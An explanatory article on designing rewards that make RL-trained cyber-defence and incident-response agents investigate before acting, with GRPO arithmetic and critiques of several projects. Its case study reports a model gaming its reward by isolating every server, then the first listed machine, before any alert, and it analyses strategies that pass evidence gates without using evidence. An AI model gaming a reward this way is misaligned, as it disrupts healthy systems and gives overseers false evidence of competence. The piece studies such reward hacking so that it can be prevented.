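# Rewarding AI agents for investigating before they intervene

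## Rewards, penalties and the order of investigating and acting

Some organisations now let AI agents help defend their computer networks. These agents are language models with tools that let them read security logs and take actions such as disconnecting a machine. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. If the rule counts only the action and its result, the agent can learn to disconnect machines without checking whether anyone has broken into them. One remedy is to base part of the score on what the agent found out before it acted.

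Suppose an agent receives an alert that a payroll server has been compromised. It can read the server's logs, isolate the server from the network, or wait. The alert may be false, and isolating a healthy server would stop payroll. But if the alert is genuine, an intruder may be moving to other machines while the agent reads the logs.

Isolating the server is a form of containment, which the US standards agency NIST describes in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) as preventing an incident from expanding. Containing a machine that nobody had compromised is a false positive. NIST recommends a preliminary review to verify that an incident has occurred, but it also warns that delaying containment to watch an attacker can be dangerous, because the attacker may gain further access or compromise other systems.

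*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) presents a simulator built around this kind of decision. The defending agent can query logs, open emails and alerts, isolate a machine, block an internet domain or reset an account. A second language model plays the attacker, which starts with a phishing email and uses stolen credentials to reach other machines and then the data, unless the defender contains it. By default, the defender has 15 steps.

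### The incident in the terms of reinforcement learning

The *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, here the language model. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose them, usually a set of probabilities. For an alert like this one, the agent might isolate the server 70% of the time and read the logs the other 30%. An *episode* is one incident, from the first alert to the close of the case. A *reward* is a number the training environment assigns to an action or outcome, and a penalty is a negative reward. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average return.

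The agent can't directly see whether the server is compromised. It sees alerts and log entries, which are evidence that can mislead. This is called *partial observability*, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets out the usual mathematics for it. The agent in that paper assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and revises those probabilities after every observation. The model does not separate actions that gather information from actions that change things, since most actions do some of both. For example, reading a log gives the agent information but also gives the attacker time to act.

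In one example, an agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one of them. The agent can open a door or listen, and listening gives the right answer 85% of the time. The best long-run plan is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. When listening is right only 65% of the time, the margin rises to five. The payoffs don't reward listening itself, but it is worthwhile because opening the wrong door carries a large penalty. A well-trained agent may therefore investigate without being rewarded for it directly, depending on the size of the payoffs and the accuracy of what it can learn.

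### An action-only reward

An *action-only reward* depends on what the agent did and how it turned out, not on what the agent knew when it acted. The containment part of Barnes's reward is action-only. It gives +1 for each correct containment and −0.5 for each false positive, up to a cap. A separate penalty of 0.1 applies to every step.

With those numbers, isolating the payroll server at once takes one step and earns 0.9 if the server is compromised or −0.6 if it is clean. Reading the logs first takes an extra step. Assuming for simplicity that the logs show whether the server is compromised, the agent then earns 0.8 for isolating a compromised server or −0.2 for clearing a clean one and closing the case. Reading the logs first therefore earns 0.1 less when the alert is genuine and 0.4 more when it is false.

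Without the false-positive penalty, the gain from investigating first would disappear. Isolating a clean server at once would lose 0.1, while checking it would lose 0.2, so *blind containment* (containing a target without first gathering evidence about it) would score higher in both cases. Barnes says the penalty is there because, if wrong actions lost little reward, the best policy would be to contain everything.

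The score barely reflects whether the agent investigates before acting. A correct isolation based on a guess earns slightly more than one based on evidence, because guessing saves a step. The agent is penalized for guessing only when it guesses wrong. If most training incidents are real attacks, wrong guesses are rare, and the agent may keep guessing when deployed in a network where most alerts are false.

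### How GRPO turns scores into learning

Several of the training projects in this field use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The model attempts the same task several times (64 times per question in the original work), and the method compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

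The standard deviation measures how widely the group's scores spread around their mean. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. Older methods train a second model to predict the expected score, while GRPO uses the group's average instead.

If the server is compromised and two of four attempts isolate it at once, scoring 0.9, while the other two read the logs first, scoring 0.8, the mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The advantages are therefore +1 for isolating at once and −1 for reading the logs first. Training pushes the model away from reading logs as strongly as it would if the scores differed by much more than 0.1. If the server is clean, the same attempts score −0.6 for isolating at once and −0.2 for reading the logs first. The advantages are then −1 and +1, so training pushes the model equally strongly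 towards reading logs.

Dividing by the spread removes the difference between a small loss and a larger one. In a group with only these two behaviours, raising the false-positive penalty from 0.5 to 5 would not change any of the four advantages. Dr. GRPO, a later variant described in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), subtracts the mean but skips the division, so the larger loss keeps its larger weight.

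Neither version learns from a group whose scores are all the same. If all four attempts isolate a clean server, each scores −0.6, which is also the group mean, so every advantage is zero and training does nothing to correct the four false positives. As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes, the learning signal comes from the spread of rewards inside a group, however many of the attempts were wrong. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such tasks "zero-variance prompts". The training system in *DAPO* (2025) discards tasks that every attempt gets right or every attempt gets wrong, and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of tasks with mixed results. This keeps tasks with no learning signal from taking up space in the batch, but it also removes from training any incident that the model always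 gets wrong.

In the basic form of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt receives the same advantage. Training therefore makes a log query and the isolation that follows it both more likely or both less likely, regardless of which deserved the credit. *DeepSeekMath* includes a variant that scores each step separately, but this needs a grader for the steps.

### Making the reward depend on evidence

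*Reward shaping* means adding rewards or penalties to the basic task reward to steer what an agent learns. In *SmartSnap* (2025), for example, an agent carries out tasks in software applications and has to submit evidence that it finished. It earns 1 for completing the task and a smaller amount, such as 0.5, for submitting evidence relevant to the task, even if the task fails.

Standard advice in reinforcement learning is to reward the outcome the designer wants rather than the means of achieving it, because an agent may collect rewards for the means without ever achieving the outcome. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, for example, might do so and still lose the game. Scoring well while skipping the work the reward was meant to encourage is called a *shortcut strategy*, and it is a form of reward hacking. Any reward for investigating carries this risk.

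With an *evidence-gated reward*, the size of the reward or penalty for an action depends on whether the agent gathered relevant evidence before taking it. This is narrower than rewarding evidence-gathering in general. The training environment has to record what the agent examined and when, because the server ends up isolated whether or not the agent investigated first.

A designer can apply the gate in three ways: as a bonus for a checked success, an extra penalty for an unchecked error, or a fixed penalty for any unchecked action, right or wrong. The table shows each one applied to the payroll server, with a bonus or penalty of 0.5.

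| Server and behaviour | Action-only | Bonus for checked success | Extra penalty for unchecked error | Flat charge on unchecked action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised, isolate at once | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Compromised, read logs, then isolate | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Clean, isolate at once | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Clean, read logs, then close the case | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

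When the alert is genuine, the bonus and the flat charge both make investigating first score 0.4 higher than acting without investigating. With the extra penalty, acting without investigating still scores 0.1 higher. The penalty applies only when the server is clean, so an agent trained only on real attacks would never receive it. Under GRPO, the penalty can have even less effect. If a group contains only these two behaviours, the penalty widens the gap between their rewards, but dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards returns the gap to its previous size.

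In Barnes's scheme a missed attack carries no penalty, so an agent that closes the case without reading the logs loses only 0.1, whether or not there was an attack. A flat charge makes isolation less attractive than it was relative to closing the case, and a large enough charge could teach an agent that seldom reads logs to do nothing. A bonus makes confirmed containment more attractive, which also gives the agent more reason to look for attacks it can confirm.

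The table leaves out the harm an attacker does while the agent reads. Suppose one step of delay causes harm D when the server is compromised. Under the bonus or the flat charge, isolating at once is still better whenever D is more than 0.4. These gates make acting unchecked less rewarding but do not forbid it. That seems right for a fast-moving attack, though the size of the reduction has to bear some relation to the actual harm from delay. The flat charge also penalizes a justified emergency isolation. The extra penalty for an unchecked error does not, which is the main argument for it.

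No placement of the reward or penalty helps if the agent never investigates. When all four attempts in a group isolate the compromised server immediately, they all get the same score (0.9, or 0.4 under the flat penalty), so GRPO has no differences to learn from. The agent can learn from the gate only if at least one attempt reads the logs.

### What counts as having checked

Whatever its place, a gate also needs a test for when an action counts as checked.

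A *gate on looking* requires only that an investigation took place. Barnes applies this test in the evidence-gated action rate (EGAR), the share of containment actions that came after the agent had fetched trusted evidence about the same target. The test is easy to automate from a record of tool calls, but an agent can pass it by running a query and ignoring the result.

A *gate on finding* requires that the investigation confirmed the threat. The Cybersec OpenEnv project, described in *Teaching a 1.5B LLM to be a SOC Analyst* (2026), gives a reward of +1.5 for containing a target that an earlier investigation confirmed as compromised. With the extra penalty from the table, an agent that reads the logs, finds nothing and isolates the clean server anyway scores −0.7 under a gate on looking, where the error counts as checked, and −1.2 under a gate on finding. A gate on finding requires investigations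 that return a clear verdict. A simulator can provide one, but the logs of a real network may only make a compromise seem more or less likely.

A *gate on use* requires the decision to have depended on what the investigation returned. The examples come from agents that search for documents to answer questions. *Search-G1* (2026) multiplies part of the reward for a correct answer by two numbers, one for how sensitive the answer is to the retrieved text and one for how necessary the search was. The second number is low when the model could have answered from memory, so a search for something it already knew adds little to the reward, even if the model quotes the result. *Search-G1* also penalizes repeated searching.

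*Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) shows one way to measure how much an agent's next step depends on the text it retrieved. After each search, the method computes the probability of that step with the text visible, and again with the text masked inside the network so that it cannot affect the step. For the payroll server, this would mean hiding the log entries and checking whether isolating the server remained just as probable. If it did, the logs had little influence on the decision.

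The comparison does not detect whether the agent read the evidence correctly, because an agent that misread a clean log as proof of an attack would also depend strongly on that log. The method adds the measure to a reward for the right outcome. That reward can penalise such a misreading during training, when the environment holds the true answer.

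## A security agent that learned to disconnect machines without looking

*Teaching a 1.5B LLM to be a SOC Analyst* describes Cybersec OpenEnv, a hobby project that trained a small language model to defend a simulated company network. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches an organisation's network for intrusions.) The project ran into blind containment almost at once. Twice the model learned to disconnect machines before any alert had arrived, and each time the developer changed the reward. The second change was an evidence-gated bonus, and the developer believes the finished agent has learned to investigate before it acts. The account of the two exploits is convincing, but the evidence that the bonus stopped them is much weaker.

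### The simulated network

The defender was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, which the developer trained with GRPO on a single cloud graphics card. The developer chose a small model so that several complete training runs would fit on consumer hardware, and so that a company could run it on its own machines without sending details of its network to anyone else.

A scripted attacker moves through a fixed sequence of stages while the model tries to stop it. In one of the three training scenarios, the attacker steals a credential from the system that builds the company's software, plants a poisoned package, moves into the payment systems and copies out the company's data. In another, called federated_identity_takeover, the attacker phishes an employee, sends login prompts until the employee approves one, and then works through the helpdesk and the HR portal. In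 the third, an insider moves from the source-code repositories to a production database. The developer kept a fourth scenario, an attack on cloud credentials, out of training and used it as a test.

Each scenario runs for up to 70 or 80 steps, called ticks. The stages are the same in every run, but the attacker's timing and style vary. The attacker can be stealthy, aggressive or opportunistic, which affects how long it waits at each stage, how visible it is and how readily it looks for a way around a blocked stage.

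At every tick the model receives delayed alerts with noisy severity scores, the results of its earlier investigations, a list of valid targets and the current state of containment. It replies with one of six actions: monitor, investigate, isolate a machine, revoke an identity, block outgoing traffic or patch a machine. An invalid reply uses up the tick and incurs a penalty. Taking a machine offline brings a disruption penalty, and the agent earns a bonus if the episode ends cleanly.

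All four scenarios contain a real attack. The agent can isolate the wrong machine, or isolate one too early, but the developer describes no episode in which every alert is false and the agent should leave the network alone. Guessing is therefore safer in the simulator than in most real networks.

### Two ways to win without looking

Early in training, the average return was high. The developer then checked the standard deviation of the returns across a batch of attempts and found that it was exactly 0.0. Separate attempts against a randomised attacker should rarely earn identical scores, so this suggested that the attacker's behaviour no longer affected the score.

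The agent isolated every server in the company at tick 0. The disruption penalty was capped per tick, so once the agent reached the cap, it could isolate more machines without further penalty. With every server isolated, the attacker could not move between machines, which made disconnecting the whole company the best available policy. The developer describes the agent as choosing a single action per tick and does not explain how it isolated every server in one tick. An earlier version of the simulator may have accepted several actions at once.

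The average return could not have exposed the problem, because a policy that exploits the reward scores well. The spread of the scores was more informative. A textbook chapter on GRPO from the publisher Manning recommends tracking the standard deviation of the advantages, since it shows whether training still has a usable signal. Here the scores were identical, and GRPO learns nothing from identical scores, so further training on the task reward could not have moved the agent away from mass isolation. Any behaviour that always earns the same score would also produce a spread of zero, so someone still has to read the attempts to identify the shortcut.

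The developer removed the cap, so the penalty grew in proportion to the number of isolated machines. Isolating every machine now incurred a large penalty, and the agent switched to isolating one. At tick 0, before any alert had fired, it picked the first machine on the list of valid targets. The attack was a single unbranched chain that began at that machine. Isolating it ended the attack immediately, so the agent received the full bonus for a clean finish and a penalty for only one disconnected machine.

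This shortcut depended on the simulator as much as on the reward. It worked because the machine where the attack started was listed first, and even an attacker ready to work around a blocked stage had no other way in. Shuffling the list or adding a second entry point would have weakened the shortcut, even without a reward for gathering evidence. In a real network, the same policy would disconnect whichever machine was listed first.

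### The evidence bonus and the other changes

The developer addressed this with the +1.5 bonus for containing a confirmed target, which the agent gets only if it has found the target and its success has been checked. The developer writes that isolating a machine blindly at tick 0 now "earns nothing".

That phrase could mean that blind isolation earns no evidence bonus, or that it earns no reward at all. The bonus for a clean finish made the shortcut rewarding, and the developer does not mention removing that bonus or making it conditional on an investigation. If it is still in place, the agent can still end the attack and collect the bonus by isolating the first machine on the list. The shortcut would still earn reward, so the evidence bonus would have to be large enough to make investigating earn more.

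The evidence bonus can also favour late containment over early containment. An agent can confirm a compromise only after it has happened, so stopping the attacker from taking a machine earns no evidence bonus. Waiting until the attacker has taken the machine, confirming this and then isolating the machine earns an extra 1.5. Analysts who work from alerts normally follow this order, and the developer wanted the agent to do the same. But the developer gives no figures for how far the attacks progressed before the trained agent stopped them.

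Several other parts of the training changed along with the reward. The model first learned the reply format and basic mechanics from 1,500 rows of data generated by a hand-written policy, then trained on its own attempts. The developer set the sampling temperature to 1.4, a high value that makes the model's choices more random and so produces more unusual actions. Three further reward terms (reward_action_diversity, reward_observation_aware and reward_batch_action_entropy) were meant to stop the model from settling on one repeated action.

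Any of these could have produced more investigation without the evidence bonus. An agent rewarded for varying its actions will sometimes investigate, because that is one of only six options. The developer does not define the term for being "observation aware", but it may directly reward attention to the alerts. If the hand-written policy investigates before it contains, the model could have learned that order by imitating it.

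The changes may also have depended on one another. The evidence bonus has no effect on a group of attempts if none of them includes an investigation, and the agent did not investigate under either shortcut. The high temperature and the variety rewards would have led the agent to investigate in some attempts, and the bonus could then have given those attempts higher scores. In that case the bonus would have contributed to the result, but adding it alone to the earlier training setup might have changed nothing.

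### What the trained agent scored

Training ran for 120 update steps. The share of valid actions rose to 98.3%, from about 59% when the model began learning from its own attempts. The developer compared the trained model with a heuristic, meaning a fixed set of hand-written rules, and reported these average returns:

| Scenario | Trained model | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Software supply chain | 5.52 | 2.87 |
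| Insider in the code repositories | 5.31 | 3.06 |
| Federated identity takeover | 1.14 | 2.99 |
| Cloud credentials (held out) | 5.48 | 3.05 |

The developer also tested the original Qwen model, with no training in the simulator, on the held-out scenario. It averaged 4.91 over 30 episodes, compared with 5.48 for the trained model and 3.05 for the heuristic. The developer described the trained and untrained models as "in the same ballpark" on the three training scenarios.

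The developer concludes from the held-out result that the model had learned a general pattern of waiting for a signal, investigating, confirming and only then containing, rather than memorising particular attacks. This pattern carried over to an attack the model had never seen.

### Whether the scores support that conclusion

On the held-out scenario, the untrained model already beat the heuristic by 1.86, about three quarters of the trained model's margin. Training added the remaining 0.57.

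Chance could account for much of that gap. The developer reports the spread of returns only for the identity-takeover scenario, where the standard deviation was 2.58. If returns on the held-out scenario varied as much, the difference between two averages of 30 episodes would have a standard error of about 0.67, which is larger than the gap. If the standard deviation were 1, the standard error would be about 0.26, and chance would be a much less likely explanation. The comparison would also be more precise if both models had faced the same 30 random attackers.

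Even if the improvement of 0.57 is real, it may not come from better judgement about when to contain. Invalid replies reduce the reward, and training made them rare. Suppose the untrained model gave invalid replies on 40% of the 70 ticks, close to the rate at the start of self-play. That would be about 28 invalid replies per episode, compared with about one for the trained model. A penalty of 0.02 for each would explain nearly the whole gap. The developer does not report the untrained model's error rate on this test or the size of the penalty, so the contribution could be smaller or larger.

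The developer does not state whether the reported returns include the evidence bonus. If they do, the returns partly measure how well the model learned to collect it. The trained model could then have gained its lead by collecting 11 or 12 more bonuses than the untrained model over the 30 episodes, without stopping any more attacks or disconnecting fewer healthy machines. If the returns leave the bonus out, the improvement is better evidence that training improved the network's defence.

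Success on the held-out attack is weak evidence that the agent investigates carefully, because a shortcut that exploits the simulator's structure transfers as easily as a sound habit to new scenarios with the same structure. The held-out scenario has the same six actions and the same kind of scripted attack chain as the training scenarios. If blocking the first stage still ends the attack, an agent that isolates the first listed machine at tick 0 could do well on all four scenarios.

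On federated_identity_takeover, the trained model scored less than half as much as the heuristic. The developer attributes this to ambiguous evidence and to a policy that was still exploring when training ended. Both explanations are plausible, although a settled policy can also have widely varying returns when the attackers vary. The low average does not show whether the agent contained accounts and machines too hastily or kept investigating while the attacker advanced, and those failures would call for opposite changes to the reward.

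Barnes criticises existing incident-response benchmarks for conflating taking an action with taking the correct one, and a single return obscures a similar distinction. The Cybersec results don't include a measure like Barnes's EGAR, the share of containments made after checking the target. Reporting that figure for the model before and after training would show whether the order of investigating and acting had changed. The untrained model may already have investigated first, and its return of 4.91 suggests that its policy was at least not disastrous.

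A single training run in which the agent disconnects everything is enough to show that the reward allows this shortcut, and the developer's explanation follows from the rules of the simulator. Anyone designing a similar reward can learn from the capped penalty and the unbranched attack without knowing whether the later fix worked. But the developer doesn't report a second run with the same starting data, temperature and variety rewards but no evidence bonus, which is needed to test whether the bonus improved the agent. Several runs of each kind would be better, since GRPO results can differ from one run to the next.

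People working on hobby projects have little incentive to do that extra work. Humanlearning, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face who was preparing a security environment for a hackathon, lists improvement over a baseline among the requirements and gives environment innovation 40% of the marks. Comparing the model before and after training meets the baseline requirement, even if five things changed in between.

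### Withholding the reward for an unchecked fix

*Incident Response Environment* (2026), built for the OpenEnv × Scaler Hackathon, describes a stricter gate. The agent acts as an on-call engineer for six connected software services, one or more of which have failed. The faults are ordinary breakdowns, such as memory leaks and expired certificates, rather than attacks. The agent can read logs, check metrics and health, query a database, restart a service, undo a recent software release or declare the root cause. Restarting a healthy service is the equivalent of isolating a clean machine in security.

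The project's overview gives +0.30 for a correct restart and −0.30 for a wrong one. It also describes a multiplier of up to 1.0 for fixes that follow relevant evidence and 0.0 for blind fixes. A correct restart without evidence would therefore earn nothing, whereas in Cybersec OpenEnv an unchecked success only misses a bonus. The overview does not make clear whether the multiplier also applies to penalties. If it did, a wrong restart without evidence would go unpenalized.

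The project's documents are inconsistent about whether the multiplier exists. *REWARDS.md*, the guide to the reward system, lists +0.30 for a correct restart, with no condition about evidence. It also states that all its values match the code exactly. The full technical specification, *ENVIRONMENT.md*, doesn't include the multiplier either.

The two documents do agree on the reward for naming the root cause, and it leaves room for an uninvestigated answer. A correct declaration earns 0.50, plus up to 0.20 for evidence and up to 0.30 for speed. *REWARDS.md* tells readers that a blind declaration misses both extras, but the formula it prints calculates the speed bonus from the step count alone. An agent that names the right service on step 1 of a 10-step task would earn

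0.50 + 0.30 × (10 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.77

The threshold for success is 0.6. A random guess would usually fail, because naming the wrong service lowers the score by 0.40. But in the easiest task, the opening alert shows the authentication service's processor at 99%, and that service is the correct answer, so the agent can pass by naming the service in the alert.

The agent still scores higher if it investigates first. If it read the faulty service's logs, metrics and health status before declaring its diagnosis on step 4, it would earn 0.83 for the diagnosis and about 0.23 for the three checks, though the scoring system caps the total at 0.999. The agent earns the reward for the checks whether or not they change its answer, but a penalty for repeated actions limits how often it can do so.

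The project publishes average scores for GPT-4o (0.70), GPT-3.5-turbo (0.42) and a hand-written expert (0.86), but it reports no results for agents trained with or without the multiplier. The instructions in *AGENT.md*, the guide for agents, are to investigate, identify the cause, apply a fix and then declare the cause, so they could also produce the desired order without the reward. The hand-written expert's rules require it to gather at least three types of evidence before it declares anything.

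### Separating the investigator from the executor

*Janus (AdaptShield)* divides each turn of the task into two phases so that investigation comes before intervention. AdaptShield is a simulated network of four services, and Janus is another version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained in that simulation. In the first phase, an analyst reads system measurements and can search logs, examine network traffic and look up known threats. It then writes a short assessment naming the type of threat, the target, the analyst's confidence and a recommended action. In the second phase, an executor chooses the response using the assessment, without seeing any of the original data.

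This arrangement guarantees an assessment before every containment, but not an investigation, because the analyst can skip its tools and write an assessment from the first measurements it sees. The executor cannot tell when this has happened. If the analyst confidently names a healthy server, the executor has nothing to check the claim against.

The developers trained the model on demonstrations from hand-written experts, then refined it with GRPO. They tested it on 50 fixed random seeds per task, using simulated networks built from templates it had not seen in training. In the hardest task, the attacker changes strategy partway through and the alerts include false signs of attack. The developers highlight Janus's score of 0.90 on that task, compared with 0.18 for a set of hand-written rules that used the tools.

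The supervised stage accounts for all of that improvement. On the hardest task, the model scored 0.930 on the unfamiliar networks after learning from demonstrations, then 0.902 after reinforcement learning with GRPO. On the familiar networks, its score fell from 0.960 to 0.883. Scores on the two easier tasks did not change.

On the hardest task, hand-written rules that used the investigation tools scored lower (0.18) than rules without them (0.38). The developers say this happened because the tool-using rules reacted too readily to the false signs of attack. Those rules did not learn from experience, so the result is weak evidence of how a trained agent would use the same tools. But it does show that more evidence can make containment decisions worse when some of it is misleading and the agent takes it at face value.

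AdaptShield's developers also limited the score adjustment for business impact to 0.05 per turn in either direction, so that it would not overwhelm the security score. In Cybersec OpenEnv, a cap on the penalty for disruption let an agent gain reward through mass isolation. The risk is smaller here because the main score depends on whether the response matches the attacker's actual strategy, so isolating the wrong service should lose much more than 0.05. The developers did not train a single agent that both investigates and acts, so their results cannot show whether separating the two roles helped.

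## Calculating when a reward makes it worth looking first

Before training an agent, a designer can calculate which behaviour a reward favours. For a single decision, a few lines of algebra show how large a bonus or penalty must be to change the best-scoring choice. The same algebra can also reveal shortcuts the agent could take to score well.

### One machine and one alert

Suppose an alert flags a machine, and p is the probability that an attacker has compromised it. Isolating the machine adds G to the reward if it is compromised and subtracts L if it is clean. Reading the logs first subtracts c, and we assume for now that the logs always show whether the machine is compromised. The last step, isolating the machine or closing the case, subtracts the same amount either way, so the calculation leaves that amount out.

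| Strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Isolate at once | pG − (1 − p)L |
| Look first, isolate only if compromised | pG − c |
| Do nothing | 0 |

Isolating at once and looking first both catch every real attack, so G makes no difference to the choice between them. Looking first costs c and avoids a false positive, which would have lost L with probability 1 − p. It is the better choice when

(1 − p)L > c

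With the values from Barnes (G = 1, L = 0.5 and c = 0.1), looking first is better whenever p is below 0.8. At p = 0.7, looking first earns 0.60 on average, compared with 0.55 for isolating at once. At p = 0.9, isolating at once is better, earning 0.85 on average compared with 0.80 for looking first.

Looking also has to beat doing nothing, which it does only when pG is greater than c, or here when p is above 0.1. If the agent had no way to look, it should isolate the machine whenever p is greater than L ÷ (G + L), which here is one third.

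In decision theory, the *value of information* is the benefit of learning something before choosing. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces the idea to Schlaifer, who in 1959 measured it as the expected gain in money, and to Howard, who in 1967 defined it as the most a decision-maker should pay to find out. The two measures can rank sources of information differently for someone who dislikes risk, but they agree when only the average matters, as in reinforcement learning, which aims to maximize the average return.

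For the alert, the value of a perfect look is the smaller of pG and (1 − p)L. It peaks at 0.33 when p is one third, where isolating the machine and leaving it alone have equal expected reward. It falls towards zero as the agent becomes sure either way. At p = 0.9 it is 0.05, half the penalty for looking.

### Adding a bonus, an extra penalty or a flat charge

A bonus B for confirmed containment adds pB to the average reward for looking first. An extra penalty K for an unchecked error takes (1 − p)K from the reward for isolating at once, and a flat charge F on any unchecked action takes F from it. Looking first then beats isolating at once when:

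- with the bonus, pB + (1 − p)L > c
- with the extra penalty, (1 − p)(L + K) > c
- with the flat charge, (1 − p)L + F > c

The next table shows how much more reward an agent gets by looking first than by isolating at once when the bonus, extra penalty or flat charge is 0.5.

| p | No gate | Bonus | Extra penalty | Flat charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
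| 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | −0.05 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

The bonus adds 0.20 to the margin at p = 0.4 and 0.45 at p = 0.9, so it adds the most when the agent is already nearly sure and looking is worth the least. The mismatch is much larger with the bonus of 1.5 from Cybersec OpenEnv. At p = 0.99, looking is worth 0.005 and the bonus adds 1.485.

The extra penalty, by contrast, contributes most where the agent is least sure, among alerts serious enough that the agent might isolate the machine. It contributes 0.30 at p = 0.4 and 0.05 at p = 0.9. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty of this kind, deducting 0.7 for a wrong verdict without a check and 0.3 for a wrong verdict after one. The flat charge contributes 0.5 at every probability, the same as a bonus and an extra penalty of the same size would contribute together.

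Any bonus or flat charge larger than c makes looking first better at every value of p, even when the agent is certain. With the extra penalty, there is always some level of confidence above which the agent should act at once. The penalty raises that level from 0.8 to 0.9 when K is 0.5, and to 0.95 when K is 1.5.

A bonus also changes which alerts are worth looking into. If an alert has a 5% chance of being real, looking into it loses 0.05 on average, because looking subtracts 0.1 from the reward and finds an attack worth 1 only once in twenty times. With a bonus of 1.5, the same look gains 0.025 on average. An agent trained on this reward would check machines that it should ignore. The extra penalty and the flat charge don't have this effect because they leave the reward for looking first unchanged.

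All this favours the extra penalty, as long as the rewards match the real consequences and the training incidents resemble real ones. The designer then hardly needs a gate, because L already gives the agent the right reason to look. The case for a gate is stronger when training and deployment differ. Suppose 95% of training alerts are genuine, only 20% of the alerts in the real network are, and the agent can't tell the two kinds apart. In training, isolating at once earns 0.925 per alert and looking first earns 0.85. In deployment, isolating at once loses 0.2, while looking first would earn 0.1.

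The designer would need an extra penalty above 1.5 to make looking first the better choice during that training, but a bonus of about 0.08 would be enough. The bonus's strong effect at high probabilities is a fault elsewhere, but it helps here because the training incidents understate the value of looking. Adding false alarms to those incidents would fix this problem more directly.

### When looking gives the attacker time

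So far a look has cost the same whether or not there is an attacker. Now add the harm D that the delay causes when the machine is compromised. The average true payoff of looking first drops by pD, and looking first is worthwhile only when

(1 − p)L > c + pD

With D = 0.6, the limit falls from p = 0.8 to about 0.36, so for most alerts that deserve attention, the agent should now isolate before investigating.

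A bonus can reverse that choice. At p = 0.9, the true payoff is 0.85 for isolating at once and 0.26 for looking first. A bonus of 1.5 for confirmed containment raises the reward for looking first to 1.61, so the best-scoring agent looks first and gets the lower true payoff. This happens even though the reward counts the harm from delay in full. If the reward left that harm out, the agent would have even less reason to hurry.

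At p = 0.9, a flat charge above 0.59 or a bonus above 0.66 causes this mistake. An extra penalty would have to exceed 5.9, because it applies only in the one case in ten where the machine is clean.

The extra penalty causes harm at lower probabilities. With K = 1.5, the best-scoring agent looks first whenever p is below 0.73, about twice the proper limit. At p = 0.7, looking first lowers the true payoff from 0.55 to 0.18. So when delay is dangerous, every gate has to be small, and the designer needs at least a rough estimate of D before choosing the gate's size.

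### Scoring scripted strategies before training

The algebra soon becomes awkward with several machines, but a designer can still script a few simple strategies and calculate the expected return of each. As *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) explains, a reward function ranks possible behaviours by their expected return. The scripted strategies show part of that ranking, which the designer can compare with the ranking they wanted.

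In this example, one of ten machines is compromised, and an alert identifies the right machine 60% of the time. When the alert is wrong, the compromised machine is equally likely to be any of the other nine. The payoffs are the same as above, with no evidence gate. The right-hand column shows the scores if the designer caps the total penalty for false positives at 0.5.

| Scripted strategy | No cap | Cap of 0.5 |
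|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Isolate all ten machines | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| Isolate the alerted machine at once | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Look at the alerted machine, isolate it if confirmed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Look at one machine after another until one is confirmed, then isolate it | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Isolate one machine after another until the attack stops | 0 | 0.8 |

Without the cap, isolating every machine earns 1 for the compromised machine and loses 4.5 for the nine clean ones. Looking at the alerted machine first scores 0.1 more than isolating it immediately. This ranks the strategies roughly as a designer would want.

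The cap raises the value of isolating everything from −3.5 to 0.5, the same as looking at the alerted machine first. With any lower cap, isolating everything would be worth more than looking first. The agent reaches the cap after one mistake, so isolating another machine might then earn 1 and can't lose anything.

The last strategy's score rises even more, from 0 to 0.8, the highest in the table. This strategy disconnects the alerted machine first and, if the attack continues, disconnects the others one at a time, without examining any of them. Raising the cap to 1 would lower its score to about 0.62, below the score for checking machines one at a time.

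Barnes caps false-positive penalties by category and acknowledges that an agent can earn a high reward by trying every action. A penalty for each step offers some protection. At 0.1 per isolation, disconnecting all ten machines would subtract another 1.0 from the reward. *Teaching a 1.5B LLM to be a SOC Analyst* capped its penalty but had no per-step penalty.

The list should also include strategies that technically satisfy a gate without serving its purpose. One is to look at the alerted machine and then isolate it regardless of what the logs show. Without a gate, this strategy scores 0.3, less than isolating the machine without looking. With a bonus of 1.5, it scores 1.2, compared with 1.4 for an agent that acts on what it finds and 0.4 for one that never looks. Most of the bonus therefore rewards looking, and acting on the findings adds only 0.2.

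With an extra penalty of 1.5 instead, the score for ignoring the result depends on what counts as checking. If any look counts, the score is 0.3, which is better than the −0.2 for isolating at once. If the look has to confirm the threat, the score is −0.3, the worst of the three strategies. The agent that heeds the logs scores 0.5 under both rules. By this calculation, a penalty of 1.5 works better when the look has to confirm the threat.

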